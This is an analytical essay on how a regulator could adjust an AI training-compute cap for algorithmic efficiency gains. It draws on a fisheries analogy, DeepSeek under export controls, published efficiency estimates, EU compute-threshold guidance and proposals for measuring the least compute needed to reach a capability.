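Fishing mortality is the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock, and catchability is the fishing mortality caused by one unit of effort. If catchability rises by 5% a year, permitted effort must fall by 39% over ten years to keep fishing mortality constant. The rule for a compute cap, C = 10²⁴ / A, has the same form.

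For years, assessments of the tiger prawn stock assumed that fishing power rose 5% a year. The figure came from a 1987 study that counted only longer headropes and more powerful engines. Robins recommended keeping it even though GPS had increased fishing power further.

The regulator cut total headrope length by 25% in 2002 and by another 25% in 2005, and shortened the seasons. By 2002, the number of days fished was 55% of its 1998 level, partly because prawn prices had fallen. ABARE calculated that if fishing power resumed growing at its earlier rate, effective effort would return to its 1998 level in about nine years.

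In Scherrer and Galbraith's simulations of the world's fisheries, weakly regulated fleets with improving technology kept their catches stable for a while as the fish stock declined. A stable catch therefore did not prove that the limit on fishing was working.

AI efficiency improves much faster than fishing power. At 5% a year, fishing power takes more than 22 years to triple, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, according to an estimate MIRI cites. If a regulator revised a compute cap only every three years, the cap would be 27 times too high just before each revision.

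### DeepSeek and the export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with the rules. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or slightly worse. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training run, while Meta used 30.84 million on H100s, about 11 times as many. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also leaves out the experiments before the run.

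The number of active parameters explains nearly all of this gap. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion, so Llama 3.1 needed about 11 times as many FLOP per token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text. It is harder to explain how DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably with so few active parameters. If sparsity cuts the compute needed by a factor of two to seven, as the estimates above suggest, then better data, other algorithms and differences in training must account for the remaining factor of about 1.6 to 5.5.

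Sanderson and colleagues credit three of DeepSeek's methods, and each saves something different:

- A mixture-of-experts design reduces FLOP per token.
- Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, which saves memory.
- Mixed-precision training uses shorter numbers, which saves chip time but not FLOP.

All three help a company that is short of chips, but it is mainly the first that would help a company at a FLOP cap. Other Chinese developers have published work on getting more from limited compute, including Ant Group's study of sparse models and Alibaba's use of synthetic data in Qwen3.

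It isn't clear how much of this the controls caused. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the chip bans, never money, which suggests that the controls did limit what it could do. But Google, which wasn't short of chips, had already shown with its Switch Transformer that a sparse model could train about seven times faster than a dense one. Chinese companies might have adopted the design even without the controls.

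In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. This says little about how well better methods replaced chips, because there are several other reasons why the gap could be small or the reported compute low:

- Developers can train on the outputs of foreign models, and so benefit from compute that someone else used.
- Smuggled chips, or chips rented in other countries, would mean that a developer had more compute than the controls were meant to allow.
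- A company may choose a smaller training run because it wants a cheap model, in which case its low compute isn't a response to a shortage.

Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls. A developer could make excellent use of limited chips and still be further behind than it would have been with more.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Sanderson and colleagues sorted algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent advances help little or even do harm until developers use more compute. To test the distinction, they trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. Together, the compute-independent advances gave a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had almost no net effect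 on the larger ones.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware can slow progress but not stop it entirely. Their estimates also suggest that many of the largest gains depend on scale. They estimate the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, based on published translation results, and classify it as compute-dependent. They classify mixture-of-experts models the same way and expect their largest benefits above about 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's proposed cap is ten times that, so developers under it could still use advances that fail in very small models.

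Some of the advances they list as compute-independent wouldn't help under a FLOP cap. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic that a cap would count.

Developers also need compute to discover methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. About half would have been possible under strict caps, and Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

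But counting innovations doesn't show how much each one matters, and the half that needed more compute could have produced most of the gains. Barnett also found that, among innovations that took substantial compute, the amount required has been doubling every year. If that continued, a fixed compute limit on experiments would rule out more and more of them. However, these researchers had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they might have found ways to test the same ideas with less.

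A model of slower compute growth suggests a much larger effect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, and that A improves only through experiments, which also use compute. After a period of adjustment, this gives:

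growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + k × growth of E)

Here E is the compute used for experiments, whereas earlier it was effective compute. The constant γ measures how strongly effective compute affects the time horizon, and k measures how strongly experiments affect algorithms. If C and E grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which model size changes while the algorithms stay nearly the same. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, as it should if that part of the model is right, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't consider this evidence decisive.

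Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend behind these predictions, so the dates themselves are outdated.

The main version of the model leaves out researchers' labour, and every version leaves out longer inference and spending on data. The model therefore excludes most of the substitution that matters under a cap. Barnett's catalogue and this model could both be right if ideas that need little compute remain plentiful but large gains increasingly require compute-heavy experiments.

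### Rationing chips and capping each run

A chip shortage slows the growth of both training compute (C) and experimental compute (E), but a cap on each training run stops only C from growing. With C constant, the time horizon still grows at γ × k times the growth rate of E. If k were 1 (an invented value) and C and E had been growing at the same rate, the cap would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Freezing a company's total compute would eventually bring that rate close to zero.

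A developer who is short of chips also has different ways to respond from one who has reached a FLOP cap:

| Response | When chips are scarce | When each run has a FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Helps | Little direct help |
| Faster use of the same chips | Helps | Little direct help |
| Training for more months | Helps | Helps only if smaller batches save FLOP |
| Sparse models | Help, if there is enough memory | Help |
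| Expert-written data | Helps | Helps |
| More small experiments | Compete for chips | Remain available |
| Synthetic data from a large model | Competes for chips | Remains available if generation doesn't count |
| Longer inference | Competes for chips | Remains available |

In some ways the training compute cap is stricter than a limit on chips. A company with half the chips it wants can train for twice as long and reach the same number of FLOP, but a company at the cap can't use more FLOP by training longer.

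In other ways, a training compute cap leaves more room for substitution than export controls do. A developer that can no longer use its chips for one very large training run could still use them to run experiments, generate training data or let a finished model reason for longer. Chinese developers under the export controls have to divide a limited supply of chips among all these uses, so their experience probably understates how much a well-supplied company could do under a cap. The difference would be smaller under MIRI's draft treaty, which also restricts some research.

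## Direction and size of the index's error

Published estimates of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A regulator who used one of them to lower a cap would set it too loose if the index left out substitution, and too tight if the index treated a one-time gain as a lasting trend or depended on gains that came from growing scale.

### How researchers have built the indexes

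Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla law and let each parameter and token become more valuable over time. In simplified form:

L = k₁ / (N × gᵗ)^α + k₂ / (D × hᵗ)^β

Here, t is the number of years since a base year, and k₁, k₂, α and β are constants. Each year, better methods make a parameter worth g times as much and a token h times as much. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of g × h a year even if actual compute stays the same.

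After trying about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months, or roughly a threefold gain a year. Their 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. For 2014 to 2023, this residual index implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

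In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues built a residual index from test scores instead of loss. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then assumed:

capability = k × ln C + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with training compute, and b covers everything else. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because Meta trained each family with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

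That result depends heavily on k. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to b.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fixed-recipe index in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by measuring particular techniques. They trained transformers with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern feature at a time with an older one. They also compared transformers with the older LSTM design at several sizes, and took estimates for mixture-of-experts models from other studies. They extrapolated the results to the largest training runs and estimated that the techniques gave a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.23-fold a year.

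Even this index doesn't hold the whole recipe fixed. It includes the gain from switching to the Chinchilla law, which corrected developers' earlier practice of making large models too big for the amount of text they used. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, that gain is nearly tenfold. A strict fixed-recipe index would exclude it because the switch changes how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens.

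### How fast is efficiency improving?

Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the first two studies, now puts the gain at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This guess includes post-training, which the published estimates don't fully capture. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, but thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely because different methods support it. For example, with the same training compute, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

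The interval is very wide for setting a cap. A regulator who lowers the cap 10-fold a year for three years would end up with one that is 125 times too tight if efficiency doubles each year, or 125 times too loose if efficiency rises 50-fold a year.

Other summaries give similarly wide ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. The weighted average of its trends is 60-fold a year, but the median, according to Epoch AI, is only 16-fold. A reader of the MIRI essay objected that the result relies on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people think used compute inefficiently. Later models could match them with far less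 compute partly because those two had used so much.

Differences between developers can cause errors like this in any index based on published models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as a monthly trend would imply that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes a related objection to the 2024 index, which assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. If developers with better methods use smaller data sets because they don't need large ones, data will seem to matter less than it does, and the index will attribute too much improvement to the passage of time. If they use larger data sets, the index will attribute too little. In Whitfill's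 simulation, a true gain of 45% a year could appear as 93% in the first case or 16.5% in the second.

Limited evidence suggests that the index is too high. The exponent on training tokens is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but was estimated at about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The yearly growth rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Because the growth is exponential, correcting an error that large would reduce a threefold yearly gain to a 13% gain. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

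Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences between developers when comparing 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods they compared. Efficiency differed by up to 61-fold between developers and also varied widely among a typical developer's models. Microsoft was the most efficient, perhaps partly because of the synthetic data behind its Phi models. A cap based on the average developer's efficiency would be much too loose for a developer as efficient as Microsoft.

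| Estimate | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.6 | Experiment with small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2 | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | Loss of 231 models |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | One benchmark, shared progress only |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 38 benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | 10 | Ho's best guess |
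| MIRI | 60 | Least compute for each capability level |

### A fixed recipe misses substitution

A fixed-recipe index doesn't count substitution, so a regulator who relies on it lowers the cap too little. The error can be large even without a cap. In the experiment on recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025, better recipes alone gave a gain of 3.7, while better recipes and data together gave about 15. A regulator who adjusted a cap only for the gain from recipes would have left it about four times too high. A binding cap could make the error larger.

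### A residual index can mistake a jump for a trend

A residual index counts substitution as efficiency once it shows up in test results. The index is therefore useful for measuring what developers can build now, but not for predicting whether the same gain will happen again next year. Developers can replace a poor data set with a good one only once, though they may later find a better one.

The arrival of reasoning models shows how hard it can be to tell a jump from a trend. In the Rosetta Stone study, the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Ho and colleagues partly credit reasoning models for the faster growth, although it seems to have begun a few months before their release. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. Projecting the faster rate in 2025 would have meant assuming that developers would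 keep finding improvements of similar size, which the scores alone couldn't show.

A residual index can also be too low if it leaves out distilled models, as Ho and colleagues' index does, or if developers changed their methods after the latest tests.

### Some past gains depended on growing scale

In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute grew about 30-fold. If the pattern continued, each tenfold increase in compute would make the advantage about 2.6 times larger. A preprint of the 2024 study had instead given a single value of 7.2 for the transformer, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

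When developers keep increasing compute, a one-time invention can look like years of progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then make them larger every year without improving any algorithm. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the 2024 method would show a further tenfold gain in efficiency, even though there would have been no progress relative to the 2018 transformer.

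Under a binding cap, developers would stop getting the efficiency gains that depend on increasing compute. Of the 6,930-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated, 2,700-fold came from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which both help more at larger scale. The other improvements multiply to only about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year. If efficiency rose by 9% a year under a cap but the regulator projected 2.23-fold a year, the cap would be almost nine times too tight after three years.

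The true rate under a cap would probably be higher than 9%. Gundlach and colleagues' figure leaves out most progress in data and post-training, and relies on experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to estimate gains at around 10²³. In the contest to train a small GPT-2-style model, efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year without any growth in model scale.

Mertens and colleagues also found that, among the major developers, the compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. The later models were smaller, so growing scale can't explain the gain, though distillation from larger models might. However, they attribute 80–90% of performance at the highest scores to compute. A cap could therefore slow progress at the frontier while the compute needed to reach older capabilities kept falling quickly.

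### An illustration of a 90-fold error

Suppose a regulator wants to hold effective compute at 10²⁴ FLOP while improvements to the old recipe triple efficiency every year. The cap also leads developers to adopt better data, synthetic data and longer inference, which give threefold, threefold and tenfold gains respectively. These values are invented, but they fall within the ranges that researchers have measured.

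If the three gains are independent, together they raise efficiency 90-fold. Developers phase them in over three years, at 4.48-fold a year, so efficiency rises 13.4-fold a year (3 × 4.48) during those years and threefold a year afterward.

The fixed-recipe index in the table counts only the threefold gain. The residual index measures efficiency correctly for three years, and then the regulator projects the index's trend forward.

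| Year | True efficiency | Fixed-recipe index | Cap set with it | Residual index | Cap set with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 | 3 | 4.5 times too loose | 13.4 | Correct |
| 2 | 181 | 9 | 20 times too loose | 181 | Correct |
| 3 | 2,430 | 27 | 90 times too loose | 2,430 | Correct |
| 4 | 7,290 | 81 | 90 times too loose | 32,700 | 4.5 times too tight |
| 5 | 21,870 | 243 | 90 times too loose | 439,000 | 20 times too tight |

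The fixed-recipe index measures growth correctly after year three, but its cap stays 90 times too loose because it omits the earlier gains. The residual index has the right level in year three but the wrong growth rate afterwards, so its error grows every year.

The residual index does this well at first only because the example assumes that the index has no delay and that testers let models use the longer inference. In practice, a regulator would probably have to set each cap in advance, using the previous year's growth. The first cap would be 4.5 times too loose, because the regulator would expect a threefold gain. The next two would be correct, and the fourth would be 4.5 times too tight. By the fifth year, the regulator would have seen the slowdown and could set the right cap again.

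The example also shows why a constant yearly gain becomes implausible. By year three, the correct cap is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than half of what GPT-2 probably used and would take a single A100 chip about two weeks at its rated speed. According to the 2024 study, its trend isn't good evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. If they could, any cap would be hard to enforce. *The Closing Window* argues that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a dangerous model on one consumer chip.

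### Why the gains can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying 3, 3 and 10 is correct only if each improvement helps just as much when a developer already has the others. But filtering and rewriting both deal with poor text, so a developer who has done one may gain less from the other. A model trained on a teacher's written reasoning may also gain less from longer inference, because it may have already learned some of what it would otherwise work out that way.

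Gundlach and colleagues found considerable overlap among technical improvements. When they replaced four features of a modern transformer one at a time, the results implied a combined gain of 3.43, but replacing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

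A rough way to apply this evidence to the illustration is to compare logarithms. In the 2019–2025 experiment, the logarithm of the joint gain, 15, is 71% of the logarithm of 44, the product of the separate gains. Reducing the logarithm of 90 by the same proportion gives:

90^0.71 ≈ 25

| Improvements tested together | Product of separate gains | Measured joint gain | What 90 would become |
|---|---|---|---|
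| Data and recipes, 2019–2025 | 44 | 15 | 25 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 16.7 | 6.3 | 19 |
| Four transformer features | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3 |

The result of 3 is too low for this illustration, because a developer could gain 10 from longer inference alone. The combined gain would then be between 10 and 25. But none of these experiments tested synthetic data or inference, so the overlap could be quite different. Some improvements may even strengthen each other, as reasoning training and long inference do.

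With a combined gain of 25, the fixed-recipe index leaves the cap 25 times too loose instead of 90 times. The residual index rises 8.8-fold a year for three years. If the regulator then projects that rate forward, the cap becomes 2.9 times too tight after one more year and 8.5 times too tight after two. With a combined gain of 10, the fixed-recipe index leaves the cap 10 times too loose, and projecting the residual index's rate makes it 2.2 times too tight after one year and 4.6 times too tight after two.

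The total also depends on the task. On HealthBench, where longer inference adds almost nothing, the three gains multiply to only about 9 even if they don't overlap. For hacking, the total could be much higher.

### When the errors offset each other

A fixed-recipe index could miss substitution and also overstate progress within the old recipe. Suppose the recipe's gain falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year because developers can no longer increase compute, but the regulator keeps projecting threefold. If substitution adds a combined 25-fold gain, the cap is 3.1 times too loose after three years, 1.6 times too loose after four, and 1.3 times too tight after five. A regulator who knew about substitution but not about the slowdown might then worsen the error by tightening the cap further.

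## Ways to correct the measurement

A regulator could reduce the error by counting more inputs, measuring efficiency differently, or limiting the inputs that the cap leaves free. The most direct measurement would be to regularly test how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability when it can choose everything else. Nobody appears to have run such a test at the scale of a proposed cap. Every remedy leaves some of the error, so a regulator would probably need several.

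### Counting more inputs

The European Union has detailed rules on what counts as training compute, which it uses for a threshold rather than a cap. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers checking whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP should generally count all compute that contributes to its capabilities. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

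| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
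| Evaluating the model | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

These rules can give very different totals for the same model. In the earlier teacher-student example, the student's total is 2.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the synthetic data is private and 6 × 10²² FLOP if it is public, a difference of about 34 times. Neither total includes the compute used to train the teacher.

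In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, like Heim and Koessler's paper), Erben, Negele and colleagues discuss which compute to count. In one of their examples, AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ to train on that move. A rule that counted only the training would miss 99.8% of the compute. The same would be true of a language model that improved through a similar loop.

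Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, all compute that directly updates the model's parameters and all compute for training material that depends on the model's current state, such as AlphaGo Zero's games. Unlike the Commission, they would leave out compute for synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because they argue that such data resembles an ordinary data set and is hard to audit. UltraFeedback, one such data set, was built using 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute.

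They also warn that every definition gives developers an incentive to favour methods that it leaves out. Counting more inputs therefore shifts the point at which substitution starts. It works best for inputs that use a lot of compute, such as large teacher models and heavy sampling, and does little about inputs that use almost none. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues estimate that this training took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original model's training compute.

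The index would have to define training compute the same way the cap does. If the cap counts data generation but the efficiency factor A comes from past models whose totals leave it out, multiplying A by C combines two different definitions of compute. Few developers have published how much compute they used to generate data, so researchers would struggle to recalculate older values of A.

More precise FLOP counts wouldn't help much either. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% error margin, which is far smaller than a possible 10-fold or 90-fold error in A.

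The EU threshold still appears to be 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026. *Article 51* of the AI Act instructs the Commission to amend it when developments such as better algorithms make this necessary, but gives no formula. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models would soon pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but mainly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to *AI Act*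 (European Parliament Research, 2025). California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, uses 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Such a threshold has to rise as developers use more compute, whereas a cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall as they use compute more efficiently. European experience with updating the threshold may therefore be of limited help in updating a cap.

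### Testing how little compute is enough

For a cap, the equivalent of a cost-of-living index is:

A(t) = C*(0) / C*(t)

C*(t) is the least training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability in year t when free to choose the data, teacher, algorithm and model shape. C*(0) is the same quantity in the base year.

A regulator could measure substitution bias with a contest. It would choose a set of secret tasks and a passing score, then pay several teams to reach that score with as little training compute as possible. Each team would start at the cap and halve its training FLOP until its models failed. Another team would use the base-year recipe, adding only the technical improvements that a fixed-recipe index tracks.

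Suppose the passing score took 10²⁴ FLOP in the base year. This year the fixed-recipe team needs 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the best of the other teams needs 4 × 10²². The fixed-recipe index is then 3, while the true A is at least 25, so a cap based on the index is at least 8 times too loose. The comparison includes both substitution and the arrival of better inputs, and it doesn't require any price data.

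The regulator would have to set an inference budget. Without one, a team could keep shrinking its training run and running the model longer on each task. The budget should be in FLOP per task rather than tokens, because a token takes less compute in a smaller model. Since AISI's estimates for hacking changed so much between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, the regulator should publish results for at least two budgets.

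The corrected measurement would also have to limit spending on other inputs. In the earlier illustration with an elasticity of substitution of 1, a developer with 60 units of other inputs needs 61 units of compute to restore its old output, while one with 320 needs only 40. If spending were unlimited, the minimum compute needed would approach zero. A sensible limit might be what the best-funded developer could afford.

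Erben and colleagues call experiments on efficiency at the frontier prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could set aside money for smaller, targeted ones. Such experiments cost less under a low cap. If 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, as MIRI estimates, training runs at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and at a half, a quarter and an eighth of it would cost each team just under $2 million. Ten teams would need about $19 million for compute. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to that, and could easily cost more than the compute. At the same price per FLOP, a similar test starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would cost a hundred times as much.

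Some existing measurements approximate the least training compute needed to reach a given capability. Participants in the nanochat contest try to match GPT-2's score and may change the data, but the contest ranks them by training time on eight chips instead of FLOP. MIRI's estimate of a 60-fold yearly gain relies on published models, whose developers mostly weren't trying to minimize compute.

The contest would show only what the teams achieved, so the true minimum could be much lower. Companies with the best methods would have a reason to stay out, since a good result would tighten their cap. Publishing the winning recipes would also spread ways of getting more capability from less compute, while keeping them secret would prevent outsiders from checking the index. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, much of this work might be restricted research.

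Even a perfect contest wouldn't show how much of this year's gain will recur next year. The regulator would also need a separate contest for each important skill.

### Reweighting by spending

Another approach is to update the weights of an ordinary index using what developers spend on each input, much as the BLS now updates the CPI's weights more often. A chained index would update the weights every year. A hedonic regression could estimate the value of an input's measurable features, such as the quality scores of its documents.

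New inputs need a further adjustment, because they have no earlier price. In a 1994 paper on import prices, the economist Robert Feenstra derived one for buyers with a constant elasticity of substitution:

P = P_c × (λ₁ / λ₀)^(1/(σ − 1))

P is the change in the cost of reaching a fixed level of output. P_c is that change calculated using only the inputs that exist in both periods. λ₁ and λ₀ are those inputs' shares of spending in the new and old periods, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

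Suppose prices stay the same, no inputs disappear, and developers spend a quarter of their money on a new input, such as practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Then P_c is 1, λ₀ is 1 and λ₁ is 0.75. (These values are illustrative.)

| Elasticity | P | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 9% |

If developers spend a lot on a new input, it must be worth a lot to them. A low elasticity of substitution means the older inputs were poor replacements for it, so its arrival is worth more.

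The formula doesn't work when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 or less. In that case production would have been impossible without the new input, so its arrival would be infinitely valuable. This is a serious limitation because nobody knows the relevant σ, and it could easily be below 1.

A cap also breaks the formula's assumption that developers can buy as much of each input as they want at the market price. Suppose a capped developer spends 40 on compute, 40 on other old inputs and 20 on the new one. At an elasticity of 2, the formula gives a 20% fall in cost. But if the virtual price of compute is three times the market price, the compute is worth 120 to the developer. The new input's share is then 20 out of 180 and the fall is only 11%, so using market spending overstates the gain from this input.

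For free data sets such as FineWeb-Edu, the error goes the other way.

To use the method, a regulator would need yearly figures from each developer for spending on training compute, data generation, licensed text, expert-written material and practice tasks. It would also need prices for the inputs that existed in both years, a rule for deciding which inputs are new, and an estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues found that public figures are scarce. Erben and colleagues add that there is no standard way to measure training costs, and that it is unclear whether to include staff and experiments.

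Even with all these figures, the regulator would be measuring a saving in money. A 25% fall in cost doesn't mean that a developer needs 25% fewer FLOP, and to convert the saving into FLOP, the regulator would need to know how the inputs substitute for each other. Spending data would therefore be more useful for showing which inputs are growing than for setting a cap.

### Checking finished models

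Regulators can also look for models that are unusually capable for their reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this as a way to check developers' reports, but the developer of such a model may have lawfully used an input that isn't measured.

A regulator could fit a line relating models' capability scores to the logarithm of their training compute, then identify the models far above it. In the Rosetta Stone study, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.39 units, so a model 0.39 units above the line performs as if its developer had used ten times the compute. The regulator could ask what data, teacher models and inference budget contributed to the result, and add any missing input to the index.

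A tenfold gap might not be unusual, though, because Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 61-fold between developers. And if every developer adopts a new input at about the same time, the whole line moves up and no model stands out. Fisheries scientists had the same problem when nearly every boat bought GPS.

The EU already has the legal powers for this kind of check. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities,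 even if its training compute is below the threshold.

Staffing may be a tighter limit than the law. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In 2025, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at dates up to August 2026, with uncertainty ranges running from 25 to about 2,000.

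Developers' choices can also change an evaluation's result. Martino Lena points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public classification of such choices. The token budget would be an obvious item to include.

Evaluations can detect improvements from any source, including ones nobody thought to measure. But they take place after training, so their results can help correct only the next cap. They can also miss abilities that better prompting would reveal.

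### A separate rule for inference

With a limit on inference per task, the regulator could measure efficiency at a single level of inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, allowing 100 times the base-year amount increases effective compute about 25-fold (1.4 orders of magnitude). A regulator could lower the training cap by that factor, but a direct test would be safer because the exchange rate between inference and training compute varies widely between tasks.

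Ord considers a two-level threshold that would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to benefit from long inference. The rule would still apply to the model itself, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify. Ord objects that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer bright lines.

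A limit on inference would depend on how people use a model. Ord thinks this would be harder to govern, because current thresholds separate dangerous models from safe ones without regard to individual uses. The limit would also need a definition of a task. A week of programming might be one task or several hundred, and a limit set for a single question would make the longer job impossible.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them, but that doesn't mean it is reliable enough for regulation. Ansari rated none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, although controls on the provider's platform may survive.

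Most of the evidence concerns large commercial providers. A rule on their inference wouldn't reach people who run downloaded models on their own computers. As Ansari notes, it would also be more intrusive than a training cap, because monitoring individual requests reveals what people use AI for. Inspectors would have to deal with huge numbers of small requests, rather than the few large customers involved in training runs.

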